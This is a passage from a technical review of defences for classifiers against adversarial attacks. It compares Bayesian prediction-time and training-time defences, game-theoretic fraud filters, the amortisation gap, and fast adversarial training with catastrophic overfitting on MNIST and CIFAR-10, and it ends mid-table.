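The spam experiment in the thesis used logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers. Words are either present or absent, so the noisy gradient attack did not apply, and the defence relied only on uncertainty about the parameters, using five sampled settings. The two defended filters classified 94.6% and 96.0% of messages correctly when every spam message had been through the attack. The undefended versions classified 93.1% and 93.7% correctly on clean mail. Gallego Alcalá suggests that the adversary acts as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting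 its training data too closely. Another possible reason is that the attack leaves traces that a filter trained on attacked spam can learn to recognise. Results for the defended filters on clean mail would help to separate the two explanations, but the thesis does not report them.

On MNIST, the undefended network's accuracy fell to about 50% under the strongest FGSM attack. The network trained against an uncertain attacker did better than an adversarially trained one under both FGSM and PGD, and its lead grew with the strength of the attack. The experiment used the random attacks and the averaging over parameters together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

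The test was also small, with Gallego Alcalá training a simple two-layer network for five passes through 50,000 images. The result shows that the method can handle inputs far too large for the prediction-time sampler, but gives little evidence of how it would perform on large networks.

### Can p(x' | x) stand in for p(x | x')?

The distribution p(x' | x) is much easier to obtain than p(x | x'), so it would be convenient to use it instead. By Bayes' rule, p(x | x') = p(x' | x) p(x) / p(x'), so the two are equal whenever p(x) = p(x').

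Here p(x') is the probability of receiving x' after any attack, counting every original that an attacker might turn into x'. Even if x and x' are equally common among clean inputs, p(x | x') and p(x' | x) can differ. Suppose messages with "prize" alone (x) and messages with both "prize" and "seminar" (x') each make up 4% of clean mail, and the attacker adds "seminar" to half of the first group. Messages with both words then make up 6% of the mail that arrives. A third of them began with "prize" alone, so p(x | x') is 1/3, while p(x' | x) is 1/2.

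The substitution can't be right in general, because p(x' | x) need not sum to one over the original messages x. In the example, a message with only "prize" has a 1/2 chance of ending up with both words, and a message that already had both has a chance of 1, so the sum is 1.5.

The swap is exact in some special cases, such as when clean inputs are spread evenly over the whole space and the attack only adds Gaussian noise. Then x' is as likely to come from x as x is to come from x'. Arce and colleagues use this case to connect their prediction-time rule to randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. Deliberate attacks rarely have this symmetry. A spammer, for example, disguises spam as legitimate mail but has no reason to disguise legitimate mail as spam.

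Training-time defences do not need the substitution. A classifier trained on attacked inputs with their true labels can learn p(y | x') without anyone computing p(x | x'), as in the example with the counts of "prize" and "seminar" messages.

### Averaging the likelihood over attacks

Arce and colleagues build the attack into the statistical model from the start. For each training example (x, y), they imagine an attacked version x' that nobody observed and assume that the label came from x'. The probability of the label given the clean input is then an average over attacks:

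p(y | x, θ) = ∫ p(y | x', θ) p(x' | x, θ) dx'

(Their paper prints p(y | x, θ) inside the integral, apparently by mistake, since the attack would then have no effect. The next formula in the paper has the correct term.) The posterior distribution of the parameters is proportional to the prior times one such average for each training example:

p(θ) × Π_i E[ p(y_i | x'_i, θ) ]

where E averages over the attacks on x_i. The distribution of clean inputs has its own parameters, and these separate out of the formula completely. The defender can learn a robust classifier without a model of what clean inputs look like, which the prediction-time rule cannot do without.

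The posterior has no closed form, so Arce and colleagues approximate it by variational inference. They choose a simple family of distributions q(θ), in which each network weight has its own independent normal distribution, and adjust the means and spreads to bring q as close to the posterior as possible. This is equivalent to maximising a quantity called the evidence lower bound:

E_q [ Σ_i log E[ p(y_i | x'_i, θ) ] ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

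The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from the prior. The awkward part is the logarithm of an average. A program can estimate the average by sampling a few attacks, but the logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average, and so its gradient is biased. Jensen's inequality offers a way out. It states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so moving the logarithm inside gives a lower bound that is easy to estimate:

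E_q [ Σ_i E[ log p(y_i | x'_i, θ) ] ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

Each training step draws a set of parameters from q, runs a randomized attack on a batch of inputs, computes the loss, and updates the means and spreads. One random attack per input is enough for an unbiased gradient.

Moving the logarithm changes what the network learns. Suppose a spam message has two equally likely versions after the attack, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.2 for the other. The original objective takes the logarithm of the average probability, 0.55, which gives −0.60. The simplified objective averages the two logarithms, which gives −0.86. A network that gave the correct label a probability of 0.55 for both versions would score −0.60 under both objectives. The original objective therefore scores the two networks equally, while the simplified one gives a higher score to the network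 that does reasonably well on both versions.

The same preference also affects how much each version counts when the program updates the parameters. Arce and colleagues also describe an estimator for the original objective. It weights each attack by the probability that the network gives the correct label, so attacks that already fool the network count least.

| Objective | Weight on the version at 0.9 | Weight on the version at 0.2 |
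|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the average | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Average of the logarithms | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 1 |

The simplified objective is also closer to the aware rule. With a fixed attack model, the average of the logarithms is the ordinary log loss on attacked examples, so a flexible filter in the "prize" and "seminar" example would learn the correct spam probability of 2/3 for a message with both words. With the logarithm of the average, it would learn about 0.55. The difference comes from the assumption that the label depends on x', when in reality a message is spam or legitimate before anybody alters it.

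Arce and colleagues prove that their training-time and prediction-time defences generally give different predictions, even in a simple model. The input x is a single number with a mean of zero, the attack stretches it and adds noise, and the outcome y is proportional to x apart from some random error. When the received value x' is zero, the prediction-time rule accounts for the possibility that x was not zero, which makes y more uncertain. The training-time rule predicts from x' itself, so it doesn't have this extra uncertainty at zero. The two rules agree for every x' only if the defender can recover x exactly from x'.

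Adversarial training follows from this framework in two steps. First, put all the probability on the most damaging permitted attack x*. The average over attacks then has a single term, so Jensen's inequality loses nothing, and each example contributes log p(y | x*, θ). Then replace the distribution over parameters with its most probable value and make the prior flat. What remains is

min over θ of Σ_i max over x' in the budget of L(θ, x', y_i)

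where L is minus the log-probability of the correct label. This is the min-max problem again, summed over the training set. Arce and colleagues also recover adversarial logit pairing, an existing variant of adversarial training, by choosing a prior that penalises squared differences between the network's outputs at x and x'.

The framework leaves the choice of attack model open. One version in the experiments mixed four kinds of change. With probability 0.4, it only added random noise. Otherwise, it took one gradient step to increase one of three losses, each chosen with probability 0.2. Increasing one of these losses makes the network less certain of its answer. The attacker can also be a second neural network that learns to produce damaging changes.

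### What remains to compute at prediction time

Both Bayesian methods still require some extra computation at prediction time, because the classifier averages over several settings of its parameters and each setting needs its own forward pass. With five settings, as in the spam experiment, a prediction takes five times the computation of a single network, although the passes can run in parallel. Arce and colleagues correctly describe their trained model as just as fast as a standard Bayesian one, but a standard Bayesian network also does this averaging. A system that keeps five sampled settings must also store five copies of the network, whereas the variational version stores two numbers for each weight and draws settings as needed.

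The averaging uses the same parameter settings for every input. A full Bayesian treatment would update the parameters' distribution after seeing x', since an unusual input carries some information about the parameters. Arce and colleagues assume that one input carries too little information to matter, so all the learning can finish before the classifier is used. A designer who needs the fastest prediction can use a single setting, but the estimate of uncertainty will be poorer.

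### Solving the game before any input arrives

Roussillon and Loiseau precompute something different, for a game in which the attacker composes the whole input v from scratch, as a fraudster does when choosing a transaction to make with a stolen card. The defender does not know the attacker's aims but has a probability for each of m possible attacker types. An attacker of type i gains U_i(v) if v gets through and loses D_i(v) if the defender catches it. The defender's payoff from an attack is the negative of the attacker's, and the defender loses C(v) by blocking a legitimate input v.

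The defender chooses how likely it is to block each input. If it blocks v with probability π, an attacker of type i expects to gain (1 − π)U_i(v) − πD_i(v). To hold this gain to at most G_i, π has to be at least (U_i(v) − G_i) / (U_i(v) + D_i(v)). The defender wants to block as few legitimate inputs as possible, so it uses the smallest probability that is enough for every type:

π_G(v) = max( 0, max over i of (U_i(v) − G_i) / (U_i(v) + D_i(v)) )

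Roussillon and Loiseau prove that some rule of this form is optimal, so the defender has to find only m numbers, G_1 to G_m, however many possible inputs there are. At prediction time, the system computes π_G(v), draws a random threshold between 0 and 1, and blocks v if π_G(v) is at least that threshold. The randomness is necessary because a fraudster who knew a fixed threshold would stay just under it.

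To find the G_i, the defender weighs expected losses to attackers against expected false alarms, using a labelled sample in place of the true distribution. This is a linear programme whose size depends on the sample and the number of types. The defender needs the payoffs for the sampled inputs and bounds on what each type can gain, but not an estimate of how common each legitimate input is. As the sample grows, the probability that the trained rule is exactly optimal approaches one exponentially fast, although the rate can be very low in some games.

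They illustrate the method with 284,807 card transactions, of which 0.172% were fraudulent, replacing the recorded frauds with a simulated attacker who chooses the amount. The attacker gains the amount A if the payment goes through and nothing otherwise, and blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of its amount. With one type of attacker, the rule is simply

π_G(A) = max(0, 1 − G/A)

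A fraudster who tries any amount above G has an expected gain of G. In this case, the best G is the amount that a share p / ((1 − p)ℓ) of legitimate payments exceed, where p is the proportion of fraud. That share is about 29% when ℓ = 0.006 and 2.3% when ℓ = 0.074, so the bank lets fraudsters gain more when false alarms are expensive. Roussillon and Loiseau report that the trained rule blocks a €700 payment with a probability of about 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, which corresponds to a G of about €70 and €630, respectively.

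Without a historical sample, the defender can adjust the G_i after each input if it later learns whether the input was an attack and of which type. The guaranteed limit on its losses from learning this way also does not depend on the number of possible inputs.

The small number of parameters comes from strong assumptions about the attacker. The defender must be able to write down what each type of attacker would gain or lose from any input, and each type must choose its best option. The game suits problems such as fraud and spam, where the task is to detect attackers, but it does not cover an attacker who slightly alters somebody else's photograph so that a network mislabels it.

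## What is gained and lost when the reasoning moves to training?

Arce and colleagues tested training-time and prediction-time defences on the same kinds of Bayesian neural network, so their results allow a direct comparison of computation and accuracy. The networks classified MNIST digits and predicted numerical values in three regression tasks: wine quality, the energy efficiency of buildings and California house prices. The digit network had two small convolutional layers and an output layer, and the regression networks had two hidden layers of 16 units each.

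Their main training-time defence, MIX, trains on the mixture of random noise and three one-step attacks described above. Their prediction-time defence is the weighted average over stored training examples described earlier. To save memory, it uses 100 randomly drawn examples and combines them with five sampled settings of the network's parameters, so each prediction averages 500 terms. An offline version weights the five settings equally, while an online version gives more weight to settings that make the received input more probable.

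### The time saved

The times below are in milliseconds, on a single A100 graphics processor.

| Step timed | MNIST | Wine | Energy | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, per batch | 2.48 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MIX training, per batch | 4.69 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Standard prediction, per input | 1.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Online defence, per input | 2,470 | 3.39 | 3.47 | 3.44 |

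A network trained with MIX predicts as fast as a standard Bayesian one, so MIX adds computation only during training. On MNIST, MIX made each training batch about 1.9 times slower, while the online defence made each prediction about 1,500 times slower. On the regression tasks, the online defence made prediction only about five times slower, and many applications could tolerate the extra 3 milliseconds.

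The break-even point is the extra training time divided by the time saved per prediction. On MNIST, MIX adds 4.69 − 2.48 = 2.21 ms to each batch and saves 2,470 − 1.60 = 2,468.4 ms on each prediction. One prediction therefore saves as much time as MIX adds over about 1,100 training batches. A training run of 100,000 batches, for example, would take an extra 221 seconds, which the system would recover after 90 predictions.

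On the regression tasks, MIX appears to train faster than the standard method even though it requires more computation. Arce and colleagues suggest this is because they optimised the robust training code more thoroughly. If so, the MNIST figures may also understate MIX's training time, but it would have to be hundreds of times longer to change the conclusion.

The online defence could probably run in much less than 2,470 ms. If the attack model is a gradient attack plus Gaussian noise, as in the experiments, the attacked version of a stored image depends on the image and the network's parameters but not on the new input. A program could therefore compute all 500 attacked images in advance and only measure the distance from each new input to each of them, which takes about 400,000 multiplications. This would itself be a form of amortisation, and it would make the prediction-time defence far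 more competitive on small images.

### Accuracy under attack

The attacks in this test had a perturbation budget of 2, measured by Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget lets an attacker turn four pixels from black to white or change all 784 by about 0.07 each. The PGD attack took 50 steps. An entropy attack was designed to make the network as uncertain as possible, and an attack called PGD+ split its 50 steps equally between causing errors and causing uncertainty. NN50 is a training-time defence in which a second neural network learns to produce the attacks.

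| Defence | Clean | One-step | PGD | PGD+ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| MIX | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| NN50 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Online, at prediction time | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Offline, at prediction time | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

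The online defence was 11 points more accurate than MIX under PGD, the strongest attack, and less accurate everywhere else. Which is better depends on how common such attacks are. If a fraction *a* of the inputs comes from a PGD attacker and the rest are clean, MIX classifies 0.97 − 0.27*a* of them correctly and the online defence 0.89 − 0.08*a*. The online defence therefore gives more correct answers only if *a* is above about 0.42. On these figures, a designer who plans for the worst case would still choose the online defence.

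MIX also gave much better probabilities. Arce and colleagues scored them by negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the true label. Lower scores are better, and a classifier that gave every digit a probability of 0.1 would score 2.30. On clean digits, MIX scored 0.22 and the online defence 3.46. The researchers attribute the online defence's lower clean accuracy to oversmoothing, but that does not fit this score. The defence was right 89% of the time, and each correct answer scores at most 2.30, so its wrong answers must have averaged at least 12.8, which corresponds to giving the true digit a probability of about 3 in a million. A more likely explanation is that the weights fall so steeply with distance that one stored image gets nearly all of the weight, which makes the defence very confident even when that image shows the wrong digit.

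Poor probabilities matter when a system sets aside the cases it is unsure about. In another test, the researchers mixed digits with pictures of clothing, which the network had never learned to classify. They attacked the digits to cause errors and uncertainty, attacked the clothing to make the network more certain, and discarded the half of the inputs it was least certain about. At every attack strength, MIX and NN50 were more accurate on the remaining inputs than either prediction-time defence.

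Simulating more attacks during training may also remove the online defence's advantage under PGD. In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Arce and colleagues varied the number of simulated attacks per training image. With 50 attacks per image, MIX's accuracy was 0.99 on clean digits and 0.83 under PGD. The latter had a standard deviation of 0.14, too large to show that MIX beats the online defence's 0.81. With one attack per image, accuracy under PGD was 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.27. MIX's standard deviations in the main experiment were only 0.01 to 0.03, but they came from three test sets and may not reflect variation between training runs. Even if 50 attacks made each batch 50 times slower, one prediction by the online defence would take as long as ten of those batches.

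### How fair was the comparison?

Adversarial training scored only 0.14 under PGD, but this baseline was weak because it trained on an equal mix of clean images and one-step attacks without noise. A network trained this way can learn to resist a single step while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who recomputes the gradient after every step. Arce and colleagues chose one-step attacks to match the training of MIX, and later added a baseline trained on multi-step PGD. The new baseline's accuracy was still only 0.15 at a budget of 2, but it reached 0.77 at a budget of 1.

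That steep fall would be unsurprising in a network trained for a budget near 1. The attacks in MIX also had a size of 1, but they came with random noise on every pixel. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, moves a 784-pixel image by about 2.8, which is more than the test budget. MIX may therefore have done well partly because it trained on larger changes, not only because it allowed for an uncertain attacker.

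The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where both methods were trained with a budget of 1 and tested against attacks of size 2. Under PGD, MIX scored 0.79 and adversarial training 0.73. With a deeper network, ResNet-18, adversarial training reached no more than 41% accuracy on clean images. The undefended ResNet-18 reached only 81%, against 89% for the shallower network, so the set-up was poorly tuned and tells us little about either method. The researchers report no prediction-time results for CIFAR-10, so their comparison of the two placements rests only on small greyscale images and tabular data.

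The online defence's 0.81 may be too high, because the attacks may not have taken the defence into account. Arce and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model completely, but they do not say whether the attacker computed gradients through the defence's weighted average or only through the underlying network. The difference matters because the defence runs the network only on stored images, and the received input affects the answer only by changing the weights in the average, so an attack that raises the network's loss at x' targets a calculation that the defence does not perform.

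An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, would instead move x' towards the attacked versions of stored images that show another digit. Adaptive attacks have greatly reduced the accuracy of other prediction-time defences. Without a test against such an attack, 0.81 is best treated as an upper estimate. MIX runs the network directly on x', so ordinary PGD is a reasonable test of it.

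In regression too, MIX is more accurate on clean data, while the online defence is usually more accurate under attack. The figures below are root-mean-square errors, which measure the typical size of a mistake, so lower is better.

| Task | Undefended, clean / PGD | MIX, clean / PGD | Online, clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.75 / 15.19 | 0.74 / 1.09 | 1.11 / 1.11 |
| Energy efficiency | 2.32 / 8.55 | 2.27 / 2.93 | 2.96 / 3.19 |
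| California housing | 0.20 / 0.43 | 0.23 / 0.52 | 0.44 / 0.44 |

The online defence's error hardly changes under attack, but on wine and housing it is as high on clean data as under PGD. A defence whose predictions barely depended on its input would produce the same pattern. On California housing, MIX did worse under PGD than the undefended network, so training against simulated attacks does not always help.

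### Different assumptions about the label

The training-time and prediction-time defences would give different answers even with unlimited computing time, because the label depends on the original input x in the prediction-time model and on the altered input x' in the training-time model. Attacks usually fit the prediction-time assumption better, as in the spam example. The training-time assumption would suit cases where people label the altered input, such as moderators judging the edited version of a post.

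The prediction-time and training-time rules can give very different answers in the one-number model that Arce and colleagues used in their proof. Suppose x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the attack adds noise with a variance of 1, and y equals x plus an error with a variance of 0.1. If the system receives x' = 0, the prediction-time rule gives x a variance of 0.5, so its prediction for y has a variance of 0.6. For the same input, a training-time rule that uses the error's variance gives y a variance of 0.1, which is far too small if the label really came from x.

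Moving the work to training also gives up the exact prediction-time rule's update to the network's parameters based on x'. The online defence makes this update and the offline defence does not, so comparing them gives a rough idea of its value. On clean digits, the update lowered the negative log-likelihood from 10.18 to 3.46, and under PGD it raised accuracy from 0.77 to 0.81. One input was evidently quite informative here, although a network trained with MIX might gain less from the update.

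For these reasons, a designer who moves from the online defence to MIX gets a different classifier, so the timing table does not compare slow and fast versions of the same calculation.

### When the attacker is not the expected one

A prediction-time defence can switch to a new attack model between one input and the next. A trained defence has its attack model built into its parameters, so the designer has to retrain it to change that model. Retraining may still take less time overall. At the speeds measured on MNIST, 100,000 batches of MIX training take 469 seconds, about as long as 190 predictions by the online defence. With either defence, the designer also has to notice that the attacker has changed.

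Naveiro and colleagues also used their test of a misjudged spammer to compare ACRA with a game-theoretic filter. ACRA puts a probability distribution on the spammer's estimate of the chance of detection, while the game-theoretic filter treats that estimate as known. When the estimate was close to the assumed value, the two filters performed similarly if ACRA's distribution was narrow. A wide distribution made ACRA worse because it allowed for variation that did not exist. When the estimate was further from the assumed value, the game-theoretic filter lost accuracy and ACRA held up better.

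In that test, the spammer's estimates came from the same family of distributions that ACRA assumes, which gave ACRA an advantage. The researchers therefore repeated the test with uniformly distributed shifts, and ACRA again coped better. But they changed only one of the spammer's beliefs and kept the type of attack the same. If a spammer added two words when the filter allowed for one, the filter's list of possible originals would not include the true one, even if the filter allowed for more uncertainty about the spammer's motives.

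The assumed frequency of attacks also affects accuracy. Arce and colleagues trained one version of their learned-attacker defence only on attacked digits, as though every future input would come from an attacker. Its accuracy on clean digits was 0.59, compared with 0.96 for NN50, which was trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked digits. It was also less accurate under PGD, at 0.47 compared with 0.60.

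NN50 provides some evidence about attacks unseen in training. Its attacker is a small network that takes an image and its label, then outputs an average change and an amount of noise for every pixel. Each training step first updates this network to increase the classifier's loss on a batch, then trains the classifier on the images the network produces. NN50 never trained on PGD, yet its accuracy under PGD was ten times that of the undefended network. MIX trained only on single steps of size 1 and still resisted 50-step attacks of size 2 fairly well. However, all of these attacks make small Euclidean changes to an image, and no test included a rotated digit or a sticker covering part of the picture.

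Training against one attack can also leave a network more vulnerable to another. Under the entropy attack, the adversarially trained network was less accurate than the undefended one, though most of that difference was already present on clean digits. But the multi-step baseline fell from 0.95 on clean digits to 0.83 under the attack, a loss of 12 points, while the undefended network lost 7.

### The amortisation gap

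Even with the right attack model, a trained network may give worse answers than a separate calculation for each input would. Researchers who study amortised inference call this loss the amortisation gap. They typically want to estimate a hidden quantity z from observed data x when the exact posterior p(z | x) is too hard to compute. They can use variational inference to search a simple family of distributions for the best approximation q separately for each x, or train a network, called an encoder, to output a q directly.

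*Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) describes the change as moving a maximum outside an average. If F(x, q) measures how good the approximation q is for input x, then

E_x [ max over q of F(x, q) ] ≥ max over φ of E_x [ F(x, q_φ(x)) ]

The left side uses the best q for each input, while the right side uses one set of encoder parameters φ for all inputs. The difference between them is the average amortisation gap, which is accepted in exchange for much faster inference.

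The approximation can also be poor for another reason, since even the best q in the family may not match the true posterior. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) separates the two errors using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q* is the best member of the family for a given x, then

KL(q_φ ‖ p) = KL(q* ‖ p) + [ KL(q_φ ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p) ]

The term KL(q* ‖ p) is the approximation gap, and the bracket is the amortisation gap. In a made-up example, if the divergence is 0.5 for the best normal distribution and 0.8 for the encoder's output, the approximation gap is 0.5 and the amortisation gap is 0.3. A richer family of distributions would reduce the approximation gap, while a better encoder or further searching on that input would reduce the amortisation gap.

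The amortisation gap can be larger than the approximation gap. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) measured both by running a separate search for each of 1,000 MNIST images, 1,000 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, and 100 CIFAR images. On MNIST, each gap accounted for nearly half of the total error. The amortisation gap was larger than the approximation gap on Fashion-MNIST and much larger on CIFAR, so amortising added more error on harder data. A larger encoder reduced the total error, mainly by reducing the amortisation gap.

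Some of the loss comes from the encoder's design. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies networks that learn to predict a function from n observed points. If the network only averages its summaries of the points, part of the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If it also averages products of the summaries, it keeps information that the simple average loses, and this part shrinks in proportion to 1/n². In experiments, the fitted rates were n^−0.81 and n^−1.75.

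A more powerful encoder does not always help. *Amortized Variational Inference* (2023) proves that for some models no encoder can close the gap, however flexible. In a time-series experiment, a small encoder could close the gap when it received both the current and previous values, while a fairly large one that received only the current value could not. A spam filter that examines one message at a time may have a similar limitation, because a burst of near-identical messages could reveal an attack that no single message would. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder that is too flexible may overfit the training data, so accepting a larger gap in training can give better results on new data.

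Refining the estimate for each input reduces the gap but loses some of the speed. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018) found that a gradient search reached better estimates than a standard encoder, although the encoder's single pass was reasonably close. It proposes encoders that refine their estimate over several steps. The 2018 tutorial mentions a similar compromise, in which the encoder provides the starting point for a short search.

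For a classifier trained on simulated attacks, the equivalent gap is the average over received inputs of

KL( p(y | x') ‖ h(y | x') )

where p(y | x') is the aware rule's answer under the assumed attack model and h is the network's output. This is also the amount by which the network's average log loss exceeds the lowest possible value. The 11-point difference between MIX and the online defence under PGD does not measure this gap, because those two defences rest on different models.

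A small average gap is less reassuring when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose the aware rule gives a certain message a spam probability of 2/3 and the trained filter gives it 0.4. The gap for that message is about 0.14. If only one training message in a thousand is like this, such messages add about 0.00014 to the average gap, so training will barely correct the error. A spammer who discovers the weakness can then send only such messages. At every update, adversarial training searches for the current network's weak points, which makes these inputs more common in the training data. This search accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training.

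## What does the training cost, and how has the cost been cut?

Ordinary training runs each batch of examples forward through the network to get predictions, then backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) first finds attacks on the examples, then does the same. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, so a batch with T attack steps needs T + 1 pairs of passes instead of one. With ten steps, training takes about eleven times as much computation.

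The exact factor is somewhat lower because an attack step can skip part of the backward pass. By a common estimate, a forward pass takes one unit of computation and a backward pass takes two, one to carry gradients back through the layers and one to compute parameter gradients from them. An attack step doesn't need parameter gradients, so it takes 2 units instead of 3. Ordinary training takes 3 units per batch, while ten-step adversarial training takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23, or about 7.7 times as much. The designer has to repeat this computation each time the classifier is retrained.

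### Cheaper searches

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the parameters and the pixels. The program keeps the same batch for m rounds. In each round it runs one forward and one backward pass, then updates the network with the parameter gradient and the attack with the pixel gradient. The attack carries over to the next round, so it gets stronger. To keep the total computation near that of ordinary training, the program divides the number of passes through the dataset by m. With m = 8, 80 ordinary passes become 10, and the network sees each batch eight times in a row. The drawback is that each attack step uses a slightly outdated gradient, computed just before the latest parameter update.

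Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, went back to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) but started it from a random point:

δ = clip( δ₀ + α sign(∇_x L(θ, x + δ₀, y)) )

Here δ₀ is a random change within the perturbation budget, and the step size α and the clipping work as in PGD. Training takes two pairs of passes per batch, or 5 units by the count above.

A program can also use fewer search steps early in training and more later, as in *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018). A network that has just begun to learn has many weak points, so a crude search can find them. If the number of steps rises evenly from 0 to 10, the average batch takes 5 × 2 + 3 = 13 units of computation instead of 23.

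Other methods improve the starting point of a one-step attack. One of them, FGSM-PGI, stores the change it found for each training image and starts from that change in the next epoch (one pass through the training data), so each step builds on the earlier ones. This saves computation but takes a lot of memory, because each stored change is as large as the image.

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and change the loss. Let f(x) be the network's raw scores for each class, and let d = f(x + δ) − f(x) be the shift in those scores that an attack causes. They prove that the loss on the attacked input is at most

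L(f(x)) + d · ∇L(f(x)) + ¼‖d‖²

and train the network to reduce this bound. Suppose a two-class network gives an image scores of 2 for the true class and 0 for the other, and the attack changes both to 1. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.69, and the bound is 0.13 + 0.24 + 0.50 = 0.87. The last term penalises any large shift in the scores, even when the attack fails to change the label, so a weak attack still teaches the network something. The extra cost is small because the gradient with respect to the scores has a simple formula. The bound only covers the change that the attack found, so it proves nothing about other changes, unlike the bounds used in training for certificates.

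### Catastrophic overfitting

Partway through one-step training, a network can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to PGD while still resisting the one-step attack used in training. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, is easy to miss because the training loss looks normal and accuracy on clean images usually improves.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse by training a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. When Pan repeated the run and saved the network every 25 batches, the fall took only about 75 batches. In another set of measurements over 100 batches, PGD accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine similarity between the directions of the training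 attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero. The training attack no longer produced harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on harmless ones.

Three accounts from 2026 explain the collapse differently. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute it to the fixed size of the attack. If every training attack moves an image by the same large distance, the network can learn to be correct at that distance and wrong at shorter ones. In a collapsed network with a training budget of 8/255, they found that accuracy was high against FGSM attacks of size 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. PGD can stop at any distance, so it finds the shorter distances where the network is wrong.

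Their remedy is to vary the step size according to how curved the loss is. At the starting point, the loss rises at a certain rate in the direction of the attack. Let v be the rate after the step divided by the rate before it. If the loss follows a parabola and the rate has fallen to v after a step of size α₀, the loss peaks at a distance of

α₀ / (1 − v)

If the rate has halved, for instance, the peak is at 2α₀. SORA keeps a running average of v, uses this formula to set a maximum step size, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and that maximum. This adds almost no computation because training already computes the gradients before and after the step. The similarity between the two gradients also gives early warning of the collapse. In one run, it began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently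 prevented the collapse with the same settings for every dataset and network.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network output a chosen label. A training attack uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the change it makes to the image can contain information about that label. The network may then learn to predict the label from that change instead of from the original image. This would explain why collapsed networks are at least as accurate on attacked training images as on clean ones. In one run with FGSM from a random start, the final network correctly classified 81% of clean test images and 77% of FGSM-attacked ones, but none of the PGD-attacked ones.

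The evidence for this account is mixed. Before the collapse, the attacks on different classes formed separate groups, but afterwards the groups overlapped almost completely. This suggests the gradients no longer depended on what the image showed, but such overlap is odd if the attacks carry a pattern that identifies the class. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the pattern is weak. They also tried to repair collapsed networks by fine-tuning them on clean images, as defenders do with backdoors, but the collapse soon came back. Their longer-lasting remedy penalises individual weights that are far from their layer's average.

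Pan's training program, like many, keeps a running average of the network's weights, replacing 0.05% of the average with the current values at each update. The average covers roughly the last 2,000 batches. During the collapse, the network with averaged weights kept its PGD accuracy at 44–46%. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along the way, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Because the training loss is nearly the same for the robust and collapsed networks, training has little tendency to undo the damage.

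One remedy is therefore to replace the current weights with the average when robustness falls. Pan tests the network on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch and resets it if PGD accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far. The choice of threshold matters. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under strong attacks. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, when the average was already contaminated, and final accuracy was only 7.9%.

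Resetting works only if the average stays robust, and under plain FGSM training the average eventually loses its robustness too. With no cap on resets, the program reset one such network 68 times in 100 epochs. Pan therefore combined the resets with a different one-step method, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, this method collapsed in two of four runs without resets and in none of four with them. Pan points out that seeing no collapses in four runs is compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. Another collapsed run kept a high score on the held-out images but lost its robustness on the test set, so the collapse would not have triggered a reset.

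The three accounts are compatible, since a network could gradually learn to recognise the training attack at its usual size. All three imply that a designer should test one-step training against a multi-step attack throughout the run. This adds little computation, because a small held-out sample is enough.

### What fast training achieves

Published results for fast methods are hard to compare because they come from different networks, schedules and training data. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) ran more than twenty methods three times each under the same conditions, using versions of ResNet-18, 100 epochs and no extra data. The table gives average results for nine of the methods. The perturbation budget was 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several strong attacks. Tiny-ImageNet is a harder dataset than CIFAR-10, with more classes and larger images.

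| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, time (s) | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
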